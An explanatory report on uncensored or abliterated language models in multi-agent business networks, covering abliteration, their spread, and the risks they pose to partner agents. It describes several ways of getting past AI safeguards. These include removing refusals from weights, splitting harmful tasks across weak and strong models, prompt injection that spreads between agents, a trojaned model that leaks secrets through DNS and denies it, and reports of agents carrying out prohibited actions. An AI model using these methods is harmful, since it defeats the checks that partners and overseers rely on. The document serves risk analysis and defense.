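# Agents running uncensored local models inside multi-agent networks

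## What a dark model is and how it can matter to other agents

Firms have begun to give routine work to software agents built on large language models, and some of those agents now deal with agents owned by others. Each firm chooses the model behind its own agent, and the others usually cannot check which model it chose. This becomes a problem when a firm picks a model that lacks working safety training and runs it on its own machines.

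Suppose a retailer, a supplier, a haulier and an insurer each use an agent to handle claims for damaged shipments. The agents exchange documents, agree on what broke and when, and propose who pays. The haulier's agent used to run on a commercial model, which repeatedly refused to summarise accident reports that described injuries. Someone at the haulier therefore downloaded a model that its uploader described as uncensored, installed it on the firm's own server and switched the agent to it. The agent's messages still arrive in the same format and under the same name. Nobody at the other three firms knows about the change, which may make no difference to most claims.

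### Terms

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Most developers add safety training, which adjusts the weights so that the model refuses harmful requests. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it. An uncensored model is one that somebody has built or altered to refuse fewer requests than the model it derives from. A common method is abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress the internal pattern behind refusals.

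"Dark model problem" is not a settled term. The closest published term is "dark LLM", which *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025) applies to models designed without ethical guardrails or modified through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Its examples include WormGPT and FraudGPT, whose sellers advertise them for crime. That definition also covers a commercial model that a user has jailbroken, which the company hosting it can still patch. For networks of agents, it is more useful to define a dark model narrowly, as a language model that lacks working safety training and that an operator runs on hardware the other participants cannot inspect. The hardware matters as much as the training because, as Fire and colleagues point out, no company, update or regulation can erase a copy saved on a laptop or a private server.

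An agent is a language model in a software loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the loop as planning, acting through tools, observing the result and starting again. They call the software around the model the harness. It turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and chooses its model. A counterparty is another operator's agent that one's own agent deals with. Topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom.

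*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent in the experiments by its model, role, tools, network connections and initial tasks, each of which can be set separately. The haulier changed only its agent's model, leaving the agent's job, tools and place in the network the same.

### What the swap removes

Suppose the haulier's agent receives a document containing a request to send the claimant's medical file to an outside address. Several guardrails (safeguards against harmful behaviour, whether trained into the model or placed around it in software) may prevent the leak. A filter such as Meta's Llama Guard or IBM's Granite Guardian can flag the text before the model reads it. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, may forbid sending medical files. A model with safety training may refuse. If the model complies, the harness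 still has to turn its text output into an action, and the agent's tool permissions may not include outgoing mail. A sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, may have no route to the internet. Finally, the harness may hold the action until a person approves it.

An uncensored model lacks trained refusal, but most of the other safeguards remain. The system prompt may not, since it works only if the model follows it. A sandbox is also not always as closed as its operator believes. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) started two supposedly separate environments of mini-SWE-agent, a public coding agent, on default settings. They were able to read fresh data from one environment that they had placed only in the other. Cutting the receiving environment's network connection stopped the leak.

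The haulier owns the filter, the permissions and the sandbox on his server, and can switch them off as easily as he changed the model. The retailer can count only on the safeguards it runs itself: the filter on what its own agent reads, the limits on what that agent may do, and the human signature on a payment. Trained refusal was unusual because an outside developer, with no stake in the claim, had built it into an agent that the haulier ran. Without it, the other firms lose a protection that they never controlled and may not have known they were relying on.

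### Local, uncensored, malicious and unsafe

A model keeps its safety training when someone runs it on their own hardware. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) ran the official releases of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen on ordinary self-hosting software. On six sensitive prompts, the official versions refused all or nearly all of the time, while abliterated copies of the same two models refused between 0 and 17% of the time. Fafuła claims only that these prompts confirm that the models were labeled correctly, and six prompts are too few to measure a refusal rate. A firm that wants to keep its data in-house can do so with a model that still refuses.

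An uncensored model need not be malicious either. The same study had the original and abliterated versions of each model predict weekly whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall, for a total of 21,600 decisions over 18 weeks. None of the models ever refused, and the abliterated ones always returned valid answers, but their predictions differed from the originals'. Abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. One financial task and one uploader's edits are weak evidence of how such a model would handle freight claims. Still, the haulier's partners may get different decisions from its model than from the original, even on claims the original would not refuse.

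Another kind of alteration can make a model malicious. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that a model further trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect went away. The paper traces the effect in one Qwen model to a pattern that existed before the extra training. Blocking that pattern during the training cut broadly misaligned behaviour from 27.7% to zero. This suggests that few refusals and a general tendency towards harm are separate properties. The haulier therefore cannot tell from the word "uncensored" on a download page which of them he is getting.

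A network of models with guardrails can also be unsafe. Srinivasan and colleagues had one manager agent and eight coder agents, all running the same safety-trained model, build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for one written by a single agent. The gap was 35 or 36 points with two other recent models and 5 points or less with two weaker ones. Agents in the teams tended to focus on their own subtasks and leave the overall result to others.

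A model with its safeguards intact can also be the weak link in a network. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records in a store of files and asked agents a question that the genuine record answered. Claude Opus 5 adopted the most elaborate set of forgeries in 1 of 180 trials when it searched the store itself, and in 75 when it had to rely on a search by the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. With a second Opus 5 as the helper, it never adopted them. The weaker helper made this difference only for forgeries that Opus 5 catches by itself, and Opus 5 working alone failed nearly every time on some of the others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that small changes in the agents or their connections can dramatically change the behaviour of the whole group. So a bad outcome in the claims network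 would not prove that anyone was running a dark model.

### Who runs one

Some operators intend harm. Cyberoo's *LLM attack workflows*, published on the security firm's own site, describes a dark-web thread in which users discuss running uncensored models locally, coordinating several agents and lowering the cost of each useful output. Forum talk is stronger evidence of interest than of working attacks.

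The haulier is a different sort of operator who wants his accident reports summarised. He would be surprised to learn that he had created a security problem, and he would probably switch back to his previous model if a partner asked.

An operator may also not know what he has downloaded. Fafuła found that the abliterated Gemma copy's outdated chat template, the file that lays out messages before the model reads them, garbled the system prompt. He caught the fault by comparing what the two versions received, token by token, and discarded the whole run, which few haulage firms will do. A fault can also be deliberate. *The Challenge of Monitoring Covert Interactions and Behavioral Shifts in LLM Agents*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes altering a model's weights so that it behaves well for a thousand interactions and turns bad when a keyword appears. Until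 the keyword appears, someone who sees only the model's answers would see nothing wrong.

These differences determine which remedies can work. A contract clause gives the haulier a reason to change his model, but it will not stop somebody who joined the network to commit fraud. The operator who does not know what he is running will sign the clause in good faith even though his model does not comply with it.

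### Three routes to the other agents

A dark model can do the part of a task that the other agents refuse. The insurer's agent might write an inspection certificate but decline to backdate it, and the haulier's agent then only has to change the date. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this approach on computer code. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of the time, wrote a sound program without being told of any harmful purpose, and the weaker Llama 2 70B then edited a security hole into it. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, compared with roughly 3% or less for either model alone. Llama 2 70B was an ordinary chat model that had not been uncensored for the test, so the approach may work even when the weaker model has some safety training.

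A dark model can also sway a joint decision. Suppose the four agents must agree on a cause of damage, and the haulier's agent insists in every round that the supplier packed the load badly. Developers train language models to be agreeable, and Reid and colleagues list the resulting deference to an apparent consensus as a risk factor for groups of agents. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, find both in theory and in experiments that a single agent can take over a group's opinion if it is stubborn and persuasive enough. The way the agents are connected also matters, and they study both star networks, in which one central agent connects all the others, and networks in which every agent talks to every other. Of the routes, this one depends least on missing refusals, since a model with its safety training intact can be stubborn too.

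The remaining way a dark model can harm other agents is by obeying a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads as data and wrongly follows as an instruction, like the line about the medical file. Some injected text also tells the agent to copy it into its own messages, so that each recipient infects the next. The dark model is then first a victim and then a source of harm, and the network has lost one of the places where the chain might have stopped. Ordinary agents don't reliably stop it either. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file systems and the power to run commands, and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. The agents complied with people who did not own them, and unsafe practices passed from one agent to another.

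### How far the experiments reach

Almost none of the experiments on bad group members use a dark model. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) gave the saboteur in a four-player cooking game the same commercial model as its teammates, plus a hidden persona tuned to make it misbehave about 30% of the time. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) uses system prompts to create its malicious partners, and Abedini and colleagues also create their attacker by prompting.

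The substitution can understate or overstate the danger of a dark model. A prompted saboteur still has its safety training, which may soften how it carries out its worst instructions, but it has also been told to do damage, and the haulier's agent has not. The evidence about the recipients carries over best, because an agent sees only the messages that reach it and cannot tell an altered model from an ordinary one playing a role. The experiments do not show how often a real dark model would send such messages.

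Wu and colleagues come closest to testing how a dark model affects other agents in a network. They used a "cracked" version of a Qwen model to write fragments of misconduct in progress, inserted these into other agents' sessions as if they were earlier work, and told the agents to continue. Across 20 scenarios and four test set-ups, the agents carried out prohibited actions in 40 to 95% of cases, compared with 0 to 5% on normal tasks. The rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harm outright. However, the cracked model only wrote the fragments and was never an agent in a network itself. Agents might well give less weight to a message from another firm's agent than to what looks like their own session's history.

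### Three governance settings

How much the other firms can do about the haulier depends on the governance they share with him. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, so it can look up which model each one uses and forbid any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, as in the claims network. Each firm can inspect its own agents, but it cannot see the design and configuration of a counterparty's agents unless the shared arrangements provide a way to check. One possible check is attestation, a signed statement, usually from secure hardware, of which software and weights a machine is running. In an open environment, agents have no common authority over them and distrust each other by default.

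The claims network is somewhat ahead of current practice. In mid-2026, the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, even internally. Pactum's agents already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but the suppliers are still represented by humans. However, a supplier or customer can have an agent take over its side of a conversation at any time. A system built to deal with people then includes a model that the system's owner did not choose and cannot see.

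## Uncensored models on Hugging Face and who uses them

The haulier probably found his model on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish or download models. Thousands of models there carry labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated".

### How abliteration works

While a language model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Each list corresponds to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that activations on harmful and harmless requests differ along one direction, which largely determines whether the model refuses. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to answer them when the researchers suppressed this direction, and adding it made the models refuse harmless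 requests.

Abliteration makes this suppression permanent without retraining. Most of the model's other abilities depend little on that direction, so they remain in place. The haulier's agent, for example, can still read a consignment note and work out who owes what.

The single-direction account of refusal turned out to be a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety reasons and those made because a request was too vague, and found that each had its own direction. Pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect on how often it refused, but removing one left other components of refusal in place. That may be why some of the abliterated copies in Fafuła's stock-prediction study still refused a few sensitive prompts.

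### What the edit costs, and how well models resist it

Careful abliteration does little harm to a model's abilities. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared 42 abliterated copies of ten models with their originals on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding. Average scores changed by −4.2 to +0.9 percentage points. All but one of the copies also refused fewer harmless requests than their originals.

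*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found larger losses in four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On three difficult tests, the edit usually lowered scores by 5 to 30% of their original value, so a model scoring 60 might drop to between 42 and 57. Young also tried a variant that removed more of the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 31B, but it lowered the model's scores by 21 points on average and by 53 on one coding test. Someone who downloads an abliterated model therefore can't tell from the label whether it is nearly intact or badly damaged.

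A model that complies with unsafe requests may still lack the skill to carry them out. Young cites an experiment in which the edit raised a model's compliance with such requests from 10% to 47%, but its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

Some researchers train models to keep refusing after abliteration. Young's review includes one method that cut abliteration's success rate on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, from 53% to 10%. With another, refusals fell by at most 10%, compared with 70 to 80% in ordinary models. Most of these defences are designed against attackers who look for a refusal direction. Defences against a different attack, retraining the model on harmful examples, did little to stop abliteration. When the attacker could keep the best of 96 attempts on Llama 3.1 8B, abliteration succeeded 79 to 98% of the time with these defences and 99% without any.

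Young's tests show why that assumption matters. After direction-based edits, Olmo 3.1 32B refused 37 percentage points more of the harmful test prompts than its predecessor did. After a newer kind of edit, which does not search for a direction, the two models refused 11% and 13%. A previously published copy of Olmo 3.1 refused only 0.7%, and its average score was within a point of the original's. Young ran most of the edits only once, and repeat runs on smaller models typically differed by about 9 points, so a small gap between two releases means little, but the 37-point gap is probably real.

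Training a model to resist the removal of its safeguards may still deter an amateur who wants to remove them himself. It does not help much against the haulier, who only needs one person to have succeeded and uploaded the result.

### How many there are

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR story published by WXXI News, reported over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gave a figure of more than 6,500 for July. But *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) had already collected 8,608 repositories, Hugging Face's term for its download pages, by September 2025.

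The 2025 study's count is the oldest of these and the largest, because it searched names, tags and descriptions for 18 terms, some as loose as "unlock" and "roleplay". NPR counted only abliterated models, and Stokel-Walker counted three tags. One altered model can also appear in several repositories that package it for different machines, so a count of repositories can exceed the number of models. A narrower count covers only models made with a single program. Its developer claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads between them, according to The Insider's Russian summary of a Financial Times report.

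Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, and that someone who starts a new cloud machine may download the same model again. A company that downloads a model once and rents it to thousands of customers counts as one download. None of these figures measures how many of the models run as agents, or how many of those agents deal with other firms.

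The study shows that models labelled "uncensored" usually do comply with more unsafe requests. It tested a selection of the altered models with requests that included writing election disinformation and helping to evade regulators. The altered models complied with 74.1% on average, and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as models with 70 billion, and more than half of the repositories used a format designed for consumer hardware, so the haulier would not need an expensive server.

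The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports higher rates for two models with their guardrails removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism, though two models are a small sample. The test also found that models with their guardrails in place were far from reliable. Across all 27 models tested, changing only the stated purpose of a request from openly harmful to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

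### Why nobody can recall a model

In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in the publication Transformer that Hugging Face had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks but left up many others without safeguards. The site's content policy seems broader than its enforcement. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a machine-written summary, the rules ban illegal content and sexual material involving minors, and require uploaders to reduce the risk that others will misuse their work to generate harmful material. An uploader who removes a model's refusals without adding other safeguards arguably increases that risk.

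The site's reluctance is understandable. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* acknowledges that openness means less control over risk, and that models are difficult to moderate as they become able to produce more kinds of content. A moderator can act on a page that advertises cyberattacks, but the page for a general-purpose abliterated model may state no purpose, and a novelist, a security tester and a fraudster can all use the same file.

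Taking down a model's page does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort by Civitai users to preserve the models by downloading them and uploading them to Hugging Face. Uncensored language models would probably survive a ban in the same way. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the program used to make the 3,500 models, told NPR that he is working to keep it available if sites like Hugging Face remove abliterated models.

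If every uncensored copy were deleted, people could still make new ones from the original models. The Financial Times journalists removed the restrictions from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, and Weidmann says he did the same to Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If a government decides that a closed model such as Anthropic's Fable 5 is dangerous, the company can cut off access. Supporters of open-weight models accept that nobody can do this for weights already released. In July 2026 a group of technology companies published a letter defending open-weight models, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) notes that they too acknowledged that released weights leave the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

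How much this matters depends on how good the released models are. The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to NPR. The Insider puts the gap at 6 to 12 months. The gap varies with the task. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, beat leading American models on some benchmarks. But when British and American government institutes tested it on a 32-step cyberattack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. They tested the version Moonshot hosted, with its safety training intact, so the result doesn't show how a copy with that training removed would perform.

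Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer or the haulier's server. The Combating Terrorism Center article calls this a logistics barrier that disappears once someone with enough hardware offers an uncensored model of that size as a service.

### Renting an uncensored model

Services of this kind already exist for somewhat smaller models. At the end of August 2026, the Palo Alto startup Abliteration.ai released a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The Chinese company Z.ai had published the original open-weight model that summer. Customers use Abliteration.ai's version through a web browser or connect their own software to it. The company told Gizmodo that its models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm (*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, 2026). It also claims that removing the refusals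 leaves the model's other abilities unchanged. The measurements on other models suggest that this may be roughly true, but the company's word is not enough to establish it.

The company's site, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers customers a filter that can allow, refuse, rewrite or redact each request, or pass it to a person. Customers write the rules themselves, so a security firm could use the filter to keep its staff within the terms of a contract, but another customer could allow every request. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the company does not yet have robust identity checks.

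A dark model therefore does not have to run on the operator's own machine. The haulier could point his agent at the rented model instead of downloading one, and his partners could no more inspect a server in Palo Alto than one in his office. The company renting him the model could close his account. However, AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* sells access to stripped versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from several providers and switches to another when one is unavailable, so the haulier might not notice if one provider cut him off.

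### Who uses them, and the case for them

There is no good survey of who uses these models, because a model that runs offline doesn't send usage data to anyone. NPR collected anecdotes. Several people on X said they used abliterated models to make pornography. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an uncensored model how much explosive it would take to destroy a building. On a crime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for Weidmann's program. These anecdotes show that such users exist but not how common they are, because people with ordinary reasons for using the models seldom make the news.

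Many of the dull reasons for using uncensored models come from other models refusing too much. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, customers complained that it refused harmless questions about biology and computer security. The haulier's trouble with accident reports is a small example of the same problem.

Other users need a model that will produce harmful material. Security teams need one to test whether their systems can withstand an AI-assisted attack, and companies that train filters need examples of what the filters should catch. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium in Nebraska, told NPR that police might use altered models to simulate terrorist plots. Researchers studying the dangers also need these models. The fragments of misconduct in Wu and colleagues' experiments came from a cracked model.

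Supporters of open models often cite Hugging Face's own experience. The company first tried using Fable 5 to investigate the July 2026 attack on it by OpenAI's agents. In Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, apparently a repost of a CNBC story, the company's head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, said that Fable 5's guardrails could not identify Hugging Face's work as defensive. The company switched to Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and, he said, contained the attack very quickly.

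This is good evidence that closed models can fail defenders who need help. It is weaker evidence that defenders need uncensored models. Jernite named Z.ai's own model, not an uncensored copy, so an open-weight model with looser safety training was apparently enough.

The companies' letter has the same limit. It defends the right to publish weights, and someone could accept all of it and still object to a service that sells models with the refusals removed. Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, counted 25 signatories on the day the letter came out, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Xinhua counted 32 a day later, including OpenAI, which the CNBC story had listed as absent. The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that outsiders can examine an open model for faults,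 while a closed one can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). The signatories also have a financial interest. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir have argued publicly that open models help to control costs, and Nvidia publishes open models of its own.

Many critics object. Gizmodo calls it reckless to respond to excessive refusals by removing all safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations finds it alarming that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Hunter worries more about the models' tone than the information they provide. Some abliterated models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement, and he fears the effect on someone who has nobody else to talk to.

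Weidmann replies that a model is a tool, like a search engine, and that a handful of companies should not decide what everyone else may ask. He argues that if only the powerful can use unrestricted models, they will stay powerful. Abliteration.ai's co-founder argues that defenders have to model bad actors to keep up with them. Some security firms told TechCrunch that they find stripped models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to train an existing model further for that work.

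Much of the dispute is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model, which nobody has measured. The supporters' examples matter less for the claims network. A security team that attacks its own systems, or a laboratory that studies harmful text, knows what it is running and can keep it away from everyone else. Neither needs to put the model behind an agent that negotiates with other firms, let alone keep quiet about doing so. The haulier could use an uncensored model to summarise accident reports on a machine with no outside connection, and an ordinary model to write messages to his partners.

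### Models that hide what they do

The haulier would know that his model refuses less, but he might not know what else its uploader had changed. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) altered a small open-weight Qwen model so that it would steal a secret, such as a password, from the machine it ran on. The model does this at the start of a conversation, and only if it can run commands. It then answers the user normally and never mentions the theft.

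The usual checks miss this. Security scanners look for files that run hostile code when opened, and this file contains only numbers. Testing the model in a chat window also reveals nothing wrong, because it has no tools there and so does not act. Running it as an agent is enough to set it off, without any keyword.

The model stole the secret in all 20 trials in which its instructions forbade it, and never disclosed what it had done in the 10 trials in which the researchers questioned it directly. The theft also worked from inside a sandbox that blocked ordinary internet traffic, because the sandbox still allowed the machine to look up internet addresses, and those look-ups carried the secret out.

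Haryati and Zychlinski built this model in a laboratory, and their experiment did not measure how many public models contain something similar. But *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that 5% of uploaders accounted for more than 60% of downloads of altered models, so one bad release from one of those accounts could reach many operators.

In the claims network, the stolen secret might be the haulier's password to the folder where all four firms keep their evidence. The retailer, the supplier and the insurer would then be exposed too, although none of them had downloaded anything. Asking the haulier's agent a few harmful questions would not reveal the problem, because a model with this fault could still refuse them all. In the experiment, a log of address look-ups revealed the theft, and the researchers recovered the secret from it. A server that answered look-ups only for approved addresses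 stopped the leak.

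## A weak unaligned model that gets help from a strong aligned one

An uncensored model small enough to run on the haulier's server will attempt almost anything, but it does many difficult tasks badly because removing a model's refusals adds little to its skill. Its operator can get help with those tasks from a stronger aligned model (here, one that refuses harmful requests), as long as each request looks harmless.

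Jones and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration of this in 2024, when they paired Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B. Other researchers had already argued that some harmful tasks can be split entirely into harmless parts, all of which a single well-behaved model could do. Jones and colleagues added a weaker model that does not refuse, which can do harmful parts if they are easy enough.

### How the work is divided

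The strong model could do the whole task but refuses, and the weak model complies but is not capable enough to do it alone. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult, harmless part with an easy, harmful one. The user gives the difficult part to the strong model and the easy part to the weak one. The strong model never produces anything it should have refused, so the user does not need a jailbreak, and training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably would not help.

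Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) state the condition formally in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. The requests q₁ to qₖ must together be enough to achieve the harmful goal h, but no single qᵢ may be enough.

Jones and colleagues model the user as a procedure that picks a model and a prompt at each turn and receives the answer. The procedure succeeds if an answer passes a fixed test for the harmful result before the turns run out. It has to be limited in some way, because a person who can already write a malicious program needs neither model. The limit is realistic when someone wants to automate the misuse and must fix the strategy in advance, or when the models are better at the task than people.

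The researchers themselves decided how to split two kinds of task between the models. One was the security-hole test described earlier. In the other, the strong model made a harmless picture and the weak model added nudity to it. For two other kinds of task, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets, the weak model proposed three harmless tasks related to the harmful one. The strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples.

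Each model also attempted the whole task alone, and then both halves of the divided task alone. The second test matters because dividing a task might help even without another model. The table gives each model's better result from the two tests, next to the result for the pair.

| Task | Weak model | Strong model | Weak alone | Strong alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a planted flaw | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3% | 0% | 43% |
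| Code with a planted flaw | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 0% | 50% |
| Code with a planted flaw | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 3% | 24% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 2% | 22% |
| Explicit images, everyday scenes | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 4% | 0% | 14% |
| Explicit images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
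| Explicit images, yoga poses | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 12% | 1% | 54% |

GPT-4 graded the code and scripts, and Claude wrote the questions, so the exact rates are uncertain. But grading errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%. The researchers graded the images without knowing which models had made them. The tweet results are much weaker evidence, because GPT-4 also simulated the readers whose opinions the tweets were meant to change.

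Pairs generally did better when either partner was more capable, but pairing did not always help. On the code task, Mixtral gained nothing from Haiku, the weakest of the three Claude models, although Haiku's help raised Mixtral's success rate on hacking scripts from 11% to 18%. Llama 2 13B did not get above 4% with any partner, although the smaller Llama 2 7B reached 11%.

### Newer models and agents

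In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) pointed out that most safety tests are too easy to show what a strong model contributes, because a weak uncensored model can pass them alone. They measured uplift, the success rate with the strong model's help minus the weak model's own rate. From 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong, that safety-trained models refused, and for which strong models willing to respond agreed on the answer.

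GPT-5 answered 1.3% of these questions correctly when asked directly. The rate rose to 45% when a small Qwen model divided each question into parts and assembled the answers, and to 51% after the researchers trained the small model on harmless questions to divide them better. The best jailbreak reached 19%. Because the questions were multiple-choice, the small model would have got some right by guessing, so the uplift is smaller than the rise from 1.3% suggests.

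Division had no such advantage over jailbreaks with models that refuse less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65% of the questions when asked directly. Jailbreaks raised that to 89%, while division raised it to only 82%.

Agents that act through tools have the same weakness. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built 253 harmful tasks in categories such as data theft and tampering with audit records. Leading closed agents often refused the whole tasks but seldom refused the parts. Three safety filters that read each part separately rated about 97% of the parts harmless. GPT-4o, an ordinary commercial model, divided the tasks, so dividing a harmful task does not always require an uncensored model.

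A weak model can also direct a team of stronger ones. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave ten difficult security puzzles to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It solved none alone and 37 to 40% when it could delegate to GPT-5.2 agents that were not told the overall goal. This is better evidence that a weak model can manage the work than that it can get past refusals, because GPT-5.2 helped just as well when the requests did not hide their purpose.

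The same paper describes a real case that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against thirty targets. An outside program split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic found the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

An operator can also get the help in advance. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an abliterated copy of Llama 3.3 70B on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmless chemistry questions. On questions about chemical weapons, this closed about 39% of the gap between the copy and a jailbroken Claude. A more capable teacher and more training data both increased the effect. Training on harmful answers worked better, so Claude's safeguards did limit the gain. But after training, the operator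 doesn't need to contact the strong model again, so its developer has no later requests to block.

### When the division fails

Dividing a harmful task fails if the difficult part is recognisably harmful. Kothamasu and colleagues give an example similar to the claims network. Adding a row to a database is harmless, but a filter readily refuses a request to add a backdated row to an audit log. The benchmark includes only tasks designed to be divisible, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of harmful tasks can be divided. In the biology test, GPT-5 answered only 48% of the parts, although the small model had written them to look innocent.

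The weak model may also fail to put the parts together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* with a Qwen model whose refusals had been removed, so their set-up was unusually close to a real dark model. The Qwen model divided each of 491 harmful programming tasks that two commercial models had refused, and sent every part once to a commercial service. The finished program worked for 262 tasks. For the other 229, some answers failed their tests or did not fit together. An operator who could retry would probably do better.

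More helpers do not always improve results. In the security puzzles, gpt-oss-120b's success rate fell to 20% when it could start twenty helpers instead of ten.

With a stronger open-weight model, dividing the task is unnecessary. GLM-5 solved 90% of the same puzzles alone, and also 90% when it delegated disguised parts to GPT-5.2. Its operator would have no reason to contact a commercial model, so no company would have any requests to monitor. As long as open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, some tasks will be possible only with closed models, and dividing those tasks will be useful.

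### Detecting a divided task

A monitor that reads a whole conversation does fairly well. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. The better ones reached an AUC of 0.95 on divided tasks, where AUC is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful conversation as more suspicious than a random harmless one. However, all of them timed their alarms poorly. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would come too late to stop the theft, but a monitor that raised alarms at message 1 would interrupt a lot of honest work.

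A user can also spread the parts over several conversations. Brown and colleagues (2025) kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests and had Llama 3 70B judge them together. This raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, but users could still cause more false alarms by mixing in many harmless requests. The method also works only if each user keeps to one account.

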